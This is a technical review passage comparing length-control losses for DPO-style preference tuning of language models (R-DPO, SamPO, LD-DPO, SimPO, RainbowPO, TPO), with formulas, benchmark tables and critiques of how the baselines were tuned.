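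$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

With enough data and a flexible enough policy, this loss has the same optimum as RLHF with a penalty of $\alpha$ per token.

The length term has a plus sign because it accounts for part of each human choice, leaving the implicit reward to account for the rest. It doesn't reward the policy for long winners, since the policy can't change the lengths of answers in a fixed dataset. Suppose the choices imply a reward difference of 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.005. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the length term supplies 0.5, so the implicit reward needs to supply only 1.0. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the implicit reward has to supply 2.0. ODIN's length head accounts for part of the choice in a similar way.

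The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same penalized objective but puts a minus sign before the length term in the loss. In the example, that would require an implicit reward difference of 2.0 for the longer winner and 1.0 for the shorter one, so anyone who copied the formula would reward length instead of penalizing it. The same survey describes offset DPO, a loss that subtracts a margin so that the policy has to separate clearly different answers by more. Subtracting a length margin would likewise make the policy favor long winners more strongly.

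### What the length term does to each pair

The gradient of the loss shows which pairs drive training. If $u$ is the whole expression inside $\sigma$, one pair contributes

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the pair's weight. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero, and $u$ is just $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$. Ordinary DPO therefore gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5, while R-DPO gives these weights:

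| $\alpha$ | Winner 100 tokens longer | Winner 100 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

With a length coefficient of 0.005, the loss gives moderately more weight to pairs whose preferred response is shorter than the rejected one. At 0.05, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer has almost no effect at the start of training, whatever the reason people preferred that response. The weight on each pair changes as the policy learns.

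The right size for $\alpha$ depends on how much lengths vary in the data. If lengths were normally distributed and independent within pairs, the means and standard deviations reported by Park and colleagues would imply that each extra token raises the log odds of winning by about 0.0007 in the dialogues and 0.014 in the summaries. The value for summaries is much higher because their lengths vary less, with a standard deviation of about 14 tokens compared with 74 for dialogues. Setting $\alpha$ to these values would cancel the average length bias in the data, but DPO lengthens answers far more than that bias would suggest, so a useful $\alpha$ may have to be larger.

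### Park and colleagues' tests

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries, with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. For each policy, GPT-4 compared 256 sampled answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

The dialogue experiments used $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.005 and 0.01. For summaries, the reported values are 0.05 in one experiment but 0.2 and 0.5 in another. The last two may be misprints for 0.02 and 0.05, because at 0.5 a winning summary 20 tokens longer than the losing one would start with a weight of only 0.00005.

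R-DPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's, though still slightly longer than the starting model's. At the same $\beta$, R-DPO's win rate was a little higher than DPO's on dialogues and a little lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, so similar win rates with much shorter answers probably mean that R-DPO's answers were somewhat better.

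R-DPO showed its largest gains over ordinary DPO when the two were compared at matched length. R-DPO with a lower $\beta$ produced answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.5$, but its win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. With 256 answers per policy, gaps of 15 to 20 points would be far larger than chance variation.

That comparison used a stronger KL penalty as the control. A high $\beta$ limits every kind of change to the policy, including improvements in quality, and the R-DPO policies had moved further from the reference policy than the $\beta=0.5$ policies of the same length. Singhal and colleagues similarly found that a stronger KL penalty in PPO shortened answers but somewhat reduced their quality. Since R-DPO is itself a length penalty, the gains of 15% and 20% show that a length penalty controls length better than a KL penalty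 does, not that R-DPO improves on a length penalty.

The length term also helped in a longer run on the dialogues. Ordinary DPO's win rate peaked early, but R-DPO's kept rising for two epochs while its answers grew little. At the end, R-DPO had the higher win rate, with answers almost half as long as DPO's and less than 40% of DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy.

However, the length term didn't remove the problem outside the training data. With a strong penalty, the implicit reward correlated negatively with length on the dataset's answers but still correlated positively with length on answers the policy wrote. The term affects training only through the lengths in the dataset, and the dataset's answers were mostly shorter than those DPO policies produce.

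### Repeating R-DPO on the policy's own answers

Collecting new pairs from the policy addresses this gap. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, do so in rounds:

1. Sample two answers per prompt from the latest policy.
2. Let a reward model choose the winner.
3. Train on these pairs with the R-DPO loss, using the latest policy as both the starting point and the reference policy.
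4. Repeat with the new policy.

The reward model chooses the pairs without a length penalty, and length affects only the loss. Chen and colleagues' method instead used the penalty to choose the pairs.

Repeated rounds of training make length bias more dangerous because each round starts from the previous round's policy. If every round reached its optimum with the same $\beta$, the policy after $k$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{k(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$, the same as after one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. The length penalty therefore compounds along with any length bias left in the reward.

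Liu and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model whose AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,376 characters. The first round used existing answers. It had no length penalty because the researchers were content for answers to grow to about 2,000 characters, the typical length for top models at the time. They then set $\alpha$ to 0.02. The length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% after the first round to 42.1% after the second and 50.5% after the third, while average length stayed between 1,938 and 2,058 characters.

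Without the penalty, answers grew to about 5,600 characters by the third round. With the penalty, the raw win rate was lower (50.3% against 57.6%), but the length-controlled rate was higher (50.5% against 45.5%), as were the scores on MT-Bench (7.02 against 6.41) and Arena-Hard (20.7% against 18.1%). A single round of ordinary DPO reached 22.1% on Arena-Hard, however. The penalized policy's accuracy on GSM8K's math problems fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the unpenalized policy, so the penalty's role in that drop is unclear.

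They searched three values of $\beta$ in each round of unpenalized training and reused the best ones with the penalty, but they report only one $\alpha$. That value was enough to stop answers from nearly tripling in length. They didn't compare the penalty with any other length fix.

### SamPO: comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss has a length bias of its own. An answer's log ratio is a sum over tokens:

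$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}s_t,\qquad s_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If every token in both answers has $s_t=0.01$, a 300-token winner gets a total of 3 and a 100-token loser gets 1, even though the policy has changed equally per token on both.

SamPO removes this difference by counting equally many tokens from each answer. Let $T_m$ be the length of the shorter answer. SamPO draws $T_m$ tokens at random from the longer one and uses

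$$\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}s_t^w-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}s_t^l,\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=T_m$$

inside the usual loss, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions. In the example, both sums equal 1 and the difference is zero.

SamPO's difference, averaged over the random draws, is $\beta T_m(\bar s_w-\bar s_l)$, where $\bar s_w$ and $\bar s_l$ are the average log ratios per token. SamPO is therefore close to length normalization with a reference policy. Lu and colleagues also tried computing the averages directly and multiplying their difference by the mean length of the two answers. They prefer sampling because they think averaging hides variation between tokens.

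The SamPO paper tested whether DPO is sensitive to length using two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The winner was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The paper trained TÜLU 2 13B on each set and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks, where the starting model scored 49.7%. With longer winners, DPO reached 51.0% and SamPO 50.8%. With shorter winners, DPO fell to 40.6%, while SamPO stayed at 49.7%. Real datasets aren't this one-sided, but the experiment is good evidence that length differences can damage DPO training and that SamPO prevents much of the damage.

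The main comparison covered the two simple controls. In the next table, the first two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback. The last two give Pythia 2.8B's win rates against its starting model, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts each. Average token counts are in parentheses.

| | TÜLU 2 13B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
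| Starting model | 10.0% (262) | 22.9% (421) | – | – |
| DPO | 15.0% (372) | 23.2% (422) | 74.5% (250) | 61.0% (54) |
| R-DPO | 13.4% (250) | 27.4% (377) | 69.0% (246) | 58.1% (47) |
| SimPO | 7.8% (336) | 31.3% (375) | 78.9% (15) | 33.3% (32) |
| SamPO, averaged | 14.5% (283) | – | – | – |
| SamPO | 17.6% (339) | 32.0% (375) | 82.8% (113) | 65.7% (70) |

SamPO did better than R-DPO in every column, but only the Llama results compare answers of about the same length. In those results, SamPO led R-DPO by 4.6 points. Its 0.7-point lead over SimPO is well within chance variation. SamPO and SimPO also had nearly the same average benchmark accuracy (64.2% and 64.1%).

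Neither control was well tuned. Lu and colleagues fixed R-DPO's $\alpha$ at 0.01 for every model. On TÜLU, this made answers shorter than the starting model's and 89 tokens shorter than SamPO's, so a weaker penalty might have done better. On dialogues, it barely shortened answers, although Park and colleagues had used the same $\alpha$ on the same dataset and model with a clear effect. The average length reported for dialogues may be an error, because it matches another method's to two decimal places.

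For SimPO, Lu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 and used one value of another parameter for Llama and a different value for the other models. With the latter value, SimPO scored below its starting model on TÜLU. On dialogues, it often produced replies like "Sure!", yet GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 79% of the time, which shows that a judge can also reward answers that are too short. Adding ordinary imitation of the preferred answers to DPO, without a length term, gave the highest dialogue win rate, 86.1% with 41 tokens.

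SamPO removes one push toward long answers by counting equal numbers of tokens, but this doesn't ensure a sensible length. Answer length also depends on SamPO's settings. In one-epoch runs on Llama, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the average answer from 420 tokens to 317 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.1% to 33.1%. Park and colleagues had found the opposite with DPO, where a lower $\beta$ gave longer answers. In a later test on updating a model's knowledge, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found that SamPO scored higher than three other existing losses on a reading comprehension benchmark, but its answers shrank to two words.

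In the only human evaluation, annotators judged answers from a 72-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. They found 78.2% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72.0% of DPO's. Lu and colleagues did not report answer lengths for this test, and they did not include a simple length penalty or length normalization in the comparison.

### LD-DPO: discounting the end of the longer answer

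*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* introduces LD-DPO, which keeps every token but reduces the weight of those past the shorter answer's length. If $\ell_p$ is that length, LD-DPO replaces the log likelihood of an answer with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\le \ell_p}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\eta\sum_{i>\ell_p}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

The weight $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The original paper calls it $\alpha$, but it isn't a per-token penalty. At $\eta=1$, the loss is ordinary DPO, and at $\eta=0$, tokens past $\ell_p$ have no effect on it. With $\eta=0.5$, a 300-token answer paired with a 100-token one counts as 200 tokens. Unlike SamPO, LD-DPO always gives less weight to the end of the longer answer, even if the most useful content is there.

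The theoretical argument for LD-DPO is weaker than it looks because it considers how fast the DPO loss changes with the probability of each answer, whereas training adjusts the network's weights. The ratio between the two rates is $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, and long answers have tiny probabilities, so the loss seems far more sensitive to a long winner. But a change in the weights moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount. The two effects cancel, which is why the gradient given earlier has the same factor, $\beta\sigma(-u)$, for both answers. A long answer can still have more influence because its log probability sums over more tokens, which is the effect Lu and colleagues describe.

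The experiments cover three model families. For each, training started from either a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned or the developer's chat model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with average response length in tokens in parentheses.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 7.3% (246) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
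| Llama-2-13B, chat | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 26.4% (471) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 10.0% (194) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 39.1% (374) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 12.1% (181) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
| Qwen2-7B, chat | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 35.1% (430) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

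LD-DPO beat R-DPO in all six settings, by 1.9 to 4.7 points. Their average response lengths never differed by more than 13 tokens, so this is close to a matched-length comparison with a length penalty. LD-DPO also had the highest MT-Bench score in every setting. On Arena-Hard, where the researchers tested only the chat models, its average win rate was 23.1%, compared with 22.0% for R-DPO and 20.0% for SimPO.

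However, the researchers tuned LD-DPO more than R-DPO or SimPO. They tried ten values of $\eta$ for LD-DPO and appear to have reported the best for each model, but they set R-DPO's $\alpha$ to 0.05 and SimPO's two parameters to one pair of values for all six settings. If all ten values of $\eta$ were equally good and their errors independent, the best result would beat the average by about 1.5 standard errors, or roughly 1.6 to 2.6 points on this benchmark. The real advantage from picking the best value is probably smaller because every run answered the same prompts, but it could explain a good part of the narrower leads.

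R-DPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05 is also extreme. The table of weights shows that training at that value starts by nearly ignoring pairs whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser. A smaller $\alpha$ with a different $\beta$ might have reached the same answer length while learning more from those pairs.

The experiments support the basic design. On the Llama-3 chat model, discounting only the winners' extra tokens shortened DPO's answers by 41 tokens, discounting only the losers' by 42, and discounting both by 85. As $\eta$ fell from 1 to 0.5, answers became much shorter and scores rose. Below 0.5, length changed little and scores dropped, so the end of a long answer seems to carry useful information about quality.

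The same table also includes independent results for SamPO. With base models, SamPO scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than R-DPO in all three cases, but its answers were also longer. With chat models, R-DPO scored higher in all three cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and its answers were shorter. In the SamPO paper, where $\alpha$ was 0.01, SamPO had the lead on the Llama-3 chat model, but that lead disappeared when other researchers used a stronger penalty.

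### A comparison by outside researchers

In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested all of these losses as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to favor one baseline over another. They chose the baselines' settings on a validation set. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with average answer lengths in parentheses.

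| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.7% (1,347) | 8.0% (1,379) |
| R-DPO | 8.2% (1,273) | 7.9% (1,359) |
| SimPO | 10.6% (1,562) | 8.4% (1,510) |
| SamPO | 11.2% (1,156) | 7.4% (1,308) |
| LD-DPO | 10.8% (979) | 7.3% (1,199) |

On Mistral, SamPO and LD-DPO scored 2.6 to 3.0 points higher than R-DPO and gave shorter answers. On Llama 2, they scored about half a point lower, a difference too small to matter. SimPO nearly tied with SamPO and LD-DPO on Mistral but gave the longest answers on both models, so averaging likelihood over tokens didn't by itself keep answers short.

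Yang and colleagues set R-DPO's $\alpha$ to only 0.003, compared with 0.01 in Lu and colleagues' tests and 0.05 in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. At that setting, R-DPO's answers were just 5% shorter than DPO's on Mistral and 1% shorter on Llama 2, whereas LD-DPO's were 27% and 13% shorter. Their results therefore don't show how R-DPO would have scored at LD-DPO's answer length.

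## Length-normalized likelihood compared with dedicated losses

The other simple control for preference losses divides an answer's log probability by its number of tokens. It adds no extra setting and takes about as much code as a length penalty. SimPO, the best-known loss of this kind, was a baseline in the tests of SamPO and LD-DPO, usually with little tuning. The SimPO paper compares a carefully tuned version with R-DPO. But SimPO also drops the reference policy and adds a margin, so its results don't show what length normalization alone contributes.

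### SimPO's loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log probability per token as the implicit reward:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The loss then asks the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by at least a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\right]$$

One reason for this design is that DPO's reward depends on a reference policy that is not used when the trained model writes an answer. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had a lower average log probability than the rejected one. Training without the reference policy was also about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation.

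The margin is easier to interpret per token. On one model, Meng and colleagues used $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.6$, so the winner's average log probability per token must exceed the loser's by $\gamma/\beta=0.8$ to reach the margin. This makes the winner's typical token about 2.2 times as likely as the loser's. On another model, they used $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0.3$, which lowers the required factor to about 1.13.

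Dividing by length changes how strongly each answer pulls on the policy. One pair contributes the gradient

$$-\beta\,s\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

where the weight $s$ is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly or by too little. In DPO, the brackets contain the two gradients without the divisions, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many terms as a 100-token one, all at full strength. In SimPO, each of its tokens counts a third as much, and the two answers pull about equally hard.

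Dividing by length also gives each token in a very short answer more weight. A token in a two-token winner has 100 times the weight of one in a 200-token winner. This may partly explain why the model that Lu and colleagues trained on dialogues with SimPO learned to reply "Sure!"

The loss does not penalize length. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens stops the reward from depending on how many terms are summed, but if the preferred responses in the data are longer because raters like long answers, the policy can still learn to write longer responses.

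### Why SimPO needs the division

In their "Base" settings, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on ordinary conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from a developer's chat model, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst for training.

They also removed or added parts of the loss on the two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and, where the paper reports them, average answer lengths in characters.

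| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% (1,477) | 26.8% (1,808) |
| SimPO | 21.5% (1,868) | 32.1% (2,193) |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% (2,345) | 19.1% (2,067) |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO with averaging | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Removing length normalization from SimPO lowered its win rate by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct. Answers became longer on Mistral-Base and slightly shorter on Mistral-Instruct, but on Arena-Hard's technical prompts both models gave longer answers. Meng and colleagues describe the output of models trained without normalization as long and repetitive, so the lower win rates probably reflect poor text as well as extra length.

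A loss that sums log probabilities without a reference policy weights a pair very differently depending on whether the longer or the shorter answer won. Suppose both answers have an average log probability of −1 per token, one has 300 tokens and the other 100, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The summed rewards are then −30 and −10. The pair gets a weight close to 1 if the long answer is the winner, because its reward is 20 below the loser's, but only about 0.000000002 if the short answer is the winner, because its reward is already 20 higher. Training therefore goes almost entirely toward making long winners more likely.

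Meng and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The policy trained without averaging gave the winner a lower average log probability than the loser when the winner was shorter. With averaging, it ranked pairs correctly on average at every length difference.

DPO doesn't start with this problem because it subtracts the reference policy's log probability from the policy's, so both implicit rewards are zero at first, however long the answers are. The unnormalized version of SimPO is therefore a worse starting point than DPO, and it scored 3.2 and 7.7 points below DPO on the two models. Much of SimPO's gain from averaging comes from repairing the damage caused by dropping the reference policy.

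Tuning may also have played a part. The paper lists no separate hyperparameter search for the unnormalized version, and a $\beta$ that suits an average is far too large for a sum over hundreds of tokens. CPO, which also sums log probabilities without a reference policy but adds a term for imitating the preferred answer, is a better-tuned comparison because Meng and colleagues searched $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for it. Mistral-Instruct trained with CPO still wrote much longer answers than it did with SimPO (3,245 characters against 2,193) and scored 8.3 points lower.

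### SimPO compared with R-DPO

The main experiments covered four settings. Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, using a stronger reward model to choose the pairs. The next table again gives length-controlled win rates and average lengths in characters.

| Setting | Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% (914) | 15.1% (1,477) | 17.4% (1,335) | 21.5% (1,868) |
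| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% (1,676) | 26.8% (1,808) | 27.3% (1,784) | 32.1% (2,193) |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% (1,082) | 18.2% (1,585) | 17.6% (1,529) | 22.0% (1,795) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% (1,920) | 40.3% (1,883) | 41.1% (1,854) | 44.7% (1,825) |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 26.0% (1,920) | 48.2% (2,000) | 48.0% (1,933) | 53.7% (1,777) |

SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in every row, 3.6 to 5.7 points above R-DPO. Its effect on length was much less consistent. In the first three rows, its answers were 17% to 40% longer than R-DPO's and 13% to 26% longer than DPO's. Its answers were shorter than both methods' only on the Llama-3 chat model.

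The Llama-3-Instruct row is the closest to a matched-length comparison. SimPO led R-DPO by 3.6 points with answers 2% shorter. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lead is probably real. With the stronger reward model, the lead grew to 5.7 points and SimPO's answers were 8% shorter. These two rows are good evidence that SimPO produced better content than R-DPO, at least as R-DPO was tuned here.

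The other three rows depend on the regression behind the length-controlled rate, which removes only part of the advantage of longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which made no correction for length in these tests, SimPO's lead over R-DPO was much larger when its answers were longer. It led by about 5 to 9 points in the three settings where its answers were 9% to 34% longer. On Llama-3-Instruct, its answers were 3% shorter and it led by 0.7 points. With the stronger reward model, its answers were 13% shorter and it led by 1.4 points. Winning with shorter answers is a good result, but these last two leads are within chance variation.

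Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But any method's length-controlled rate will usually be higher when its answers are shorter than the baseline's. The pattern also fails on Mistral-Instruct, where SimPO produced its longest answers and its length-controlled rate (32.1%) was lower than its raw rate (34.8%).

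SimPO's better chat scores sometimes came with lower accuracy in mathematics. With the stronger reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 55.7% under SimPO and to 53.0% under R-DPO. In a separate test, halving SimPO's learning rate kept nearly all of the starting model's accuracy (77.0% against 78.5%), but the length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.7% to 44.6%. On Gemma 2, a newer 9-billion-parameter model, SimPO slightly raised accuracy in mathematics, from 87.4% to 88.0%, and scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 67.8% for DPO.

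The Gemma model was the only one that human voters judged. It ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, while the model it started from ranked 36th. Its AlpacaEval answers were 17% longer than the starting model's. The vote did not include an R-DPO version.

### How well R-DPO was tuned

Meng and colleagues tried the same number of hyperparameter combinations for R-DPO and SimPO, 12 each. They tried four values of $\alpha$ and three of $\beta$ for R-DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six margins for SimPO. They also searched the learning rate separately for each method.

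The problem is the range of $\alpha$, which ran from 0.05 to 1.0, whereas Park and colleagues had used 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogues. At 0.05, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with almost no weight in R-DPO. At 1.0, a pair whose winner is only 10 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.00005. The search left out moderate penalties, which would have let R-DPO learn from most of the data.

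The resulting lengths are also puzzling, because penalties this strong should shorten answers a lot. In the LD-DPO experiments, R-DPO with $\alpha=0.05$ produced answers 19% shorter than DPO's on the Llama-3 chat model. In Meng and colleagues' tests, R-DPO's answers were only 1% to 10% shorter. Their paper lists the final settings for SimPO but not for R-DPO, so the reason is hard to find.

Comparisons by other researchers don't settle which control is better. R-DPO beat SimPO in four of the six LD-DPO settings, but SimPO beat R-DPO in both of Yang and colleagues' settings, where its answers were longer. In Lu and colleagues' tests, SimPO was ahead on Llama-3 and behind on TÜLU 2.

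The TÜLU result may come from the margin. Lu and colleagues set it to 1.4 for Llama-3 and 0.3 for all other models, including TÜLU. Meng and colleagues also chose 0.3 for a chat model, but they used 1.0 and 1.6 for models that, like this TÜLU model, had only been fine-tuned on conversations. Without a margin, SimPO lost 4.7 points on Mistral-Base. Lu and colleagues also report that SimPO collapsed when they used DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1 and trained for three epochs, so copying DPO's settings makes this control look much worse than it is.

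A matched-length comparison is also harder with SimPO than with a length penalty such as R-DPO's, which has a setting that directly controls length. SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ affect length only indirectly, so a developer may have to train several policies to get one with the required average length.

### Averaging without SimPO's other changes

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference policy and has no margin. It differs from ordinary DPO only in dividing each answer's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ by the answer's length:

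$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

On Mistral-Base, adding length normalization to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. SimPO reached 21.5%, so normalization could account for nearly all of its lead over DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO scored 32.1%.

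Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Winners tend to be longer than losers in the Mistral-Base data, but the two have similar lengths in the Mistral-Instruct data, so averaging has little length bias to remove there.

That explains why averaging didn't help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it caused a 5-point drop. If both answers have $n$ tokens, length-normalized DPO is ordinary DPO with $\beta$ divided by $n$. The drop therefore suggests that $\beta$ was wrong for the new scale, or that giving prompts with long answers a smaller effective $\beta$ than prompts with short ones hurt quality. The paper doesn't report the $\beta$ used for this variant. It doesn't report answer lengths either, so the test shows that averaging can change quality, but not whether it shortens answers.

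In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) broke ten preference losses down into seven components and added these to DPO one at a time, retuning $\beta$ after adding length normalization. All runs started from the Llama-3 8B chat model and trained on pairs of its own answers.

Averaging raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and shortened its answers from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate stayed at about 42%. With Llama-3-70B as a second judge, the averaged version also scored 3.6 points higher after length control. Further tuning brought ordinary DPO to a length-controlled win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as with averaging, but its answers grew to 2,284 characters, while the averaged version's were 15% shorter.

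They then combined averaging with two other components. One weights each pair by how uncertain the reference policy is about the answers. The other is a mixture of SimPO and length-normalized DPO. If $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the average log probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-m\beta\big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]-(1-m)\gamma$$

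Setting $m=0$ gives SimPO, and $m=1$ gives length-normalized DPO. Zhao and colleagues interpret SimPO's margin as replacing the missing reference policy with an imaginary one that favors every winner by the same amount. This fits the finding that adding a margin to DPO, which has a real reference policy, didn't help in their own tests or in those on the two Mistral models.

A value of $m$ between 0 and 1 worked best, and the full combination, called RainbowPO, reached 51.7% with 1,878 characters. Removing averaging lowered the score by 6.0 points and lengthened answers by 12%. Removing the uncertainty weights lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing the mixture lowered it by 1.1. SimPO scored 48.4% with 1,843 characters after the same three epochs. These experiments give the clearest evidence that averaging both shortens and improves answers, but they cover only one model and don't include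 R-DPO or any other loss with a length penalty.

The closest comparison between length-normalized DPO and a dedicated loss is Lu and colleagues' test of the averaged variant of SamPO on TÜLU 2. The variant scored 3.1 points lower than SamPO but produced shorter answers, so we can't tell from this result which method is better at equal length.

### How averaging resembles a length penalty

Zhao and colleagues also state, without a derivation, that averaging is equivalent to a length penalty whose strength may depend on the prompt. A simple case shows in what sense this is true. Suppose two answers to a prompt have different lengths but the same average log ratio per token, $a$. Length-normalized DPO gives them equal scores. R-DPO scores an answer at $\beta a|y|+\alpha|y|$, so it treats the two as equal only if

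$$\alpha=-\beta a$$

The average $a$ varies across prompts and changes during training, and so does the matching $\alpha$. The match is exact only for pairs of answers with equal averages. For other pairs, the two losses also differ in how large the score difference should be.

For SimPO, $a$ is an average log probability, which is always negative. The matching $\alpha$ is therefore always positive, and averaging works like a length penalty added to the unnormalized loss. For length-normalized DPO, $a$ is negative if training has made both answers less likely than under the reference policy, and averaging then favors shorter answers than DPO would. If training has made both more likely, $a$ is positive and averaging favors longer ones.

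Averaging is thus a length penalty whose strength depends on how probable the answers are. This removes the need to search for a strength, but the resulting strength is not directly tied to how much length bias the data contain. If the answers are too long, a developer can raise $\alpha$ in R-DPO, whereas length-normalized DPO has no such setting.

Anyone combining or comparing the two should check the sign of the penalty. *RainbowPO* lists R-DPO's loss with a mistaken minus sign before the length term, and the survey by Winata and colleagues, which shares an author with *RainbowPO*, contains the same error. Lu and colleagues also confusingly call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide by length.

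### A summed likelihood that stayed short

If summing log probabilities were enough to cause long answers, every loss that does so without a reference policy should produce them. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, found one that didn't. Their method, TPO, uses three answers to each prompt: a best answer $y_g$ to imitate, and a winner and a loser to compare. If $L_g$, $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the summed log probabilities of these three answers, the loss is

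$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(L_w-L_l)\big)-\lambda L_g$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. They tested it with 5,000 to 40,000 UltraFeedback prompts and on the Llama-3 chat model. On Arena-Hard, TPO's answers were among the three shortest of all the methods in every setting. The best answers in the data were not especially short, so TPO wasn't simply copying a brief style.

Imitation probably helps control length because it ties the policy to complete answers of ordinary length. When Lu and colleagues added imitation of the winner to DPO on TÜLU 2, average length fell from 372 to 308 tokens without any length term. But imitation isn't always enough. TPO becomes CPO when the best answer and the winner are the same, and CPO produced the longest answers of any loss in three of the four main SimPO settings.

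Saeidi and colleagues found that the likelihood of the preferred answer falls during CPO training, even though one part of the loss is meant to raise it. TPO avoids this conflict by imitating a separate answer. That may be why its answers stayed short, but the experiments don't isolate the cause, because in the UltraFeedback runs TPO also trained directly from a base model, while most other methods started from a fine-tuned one.

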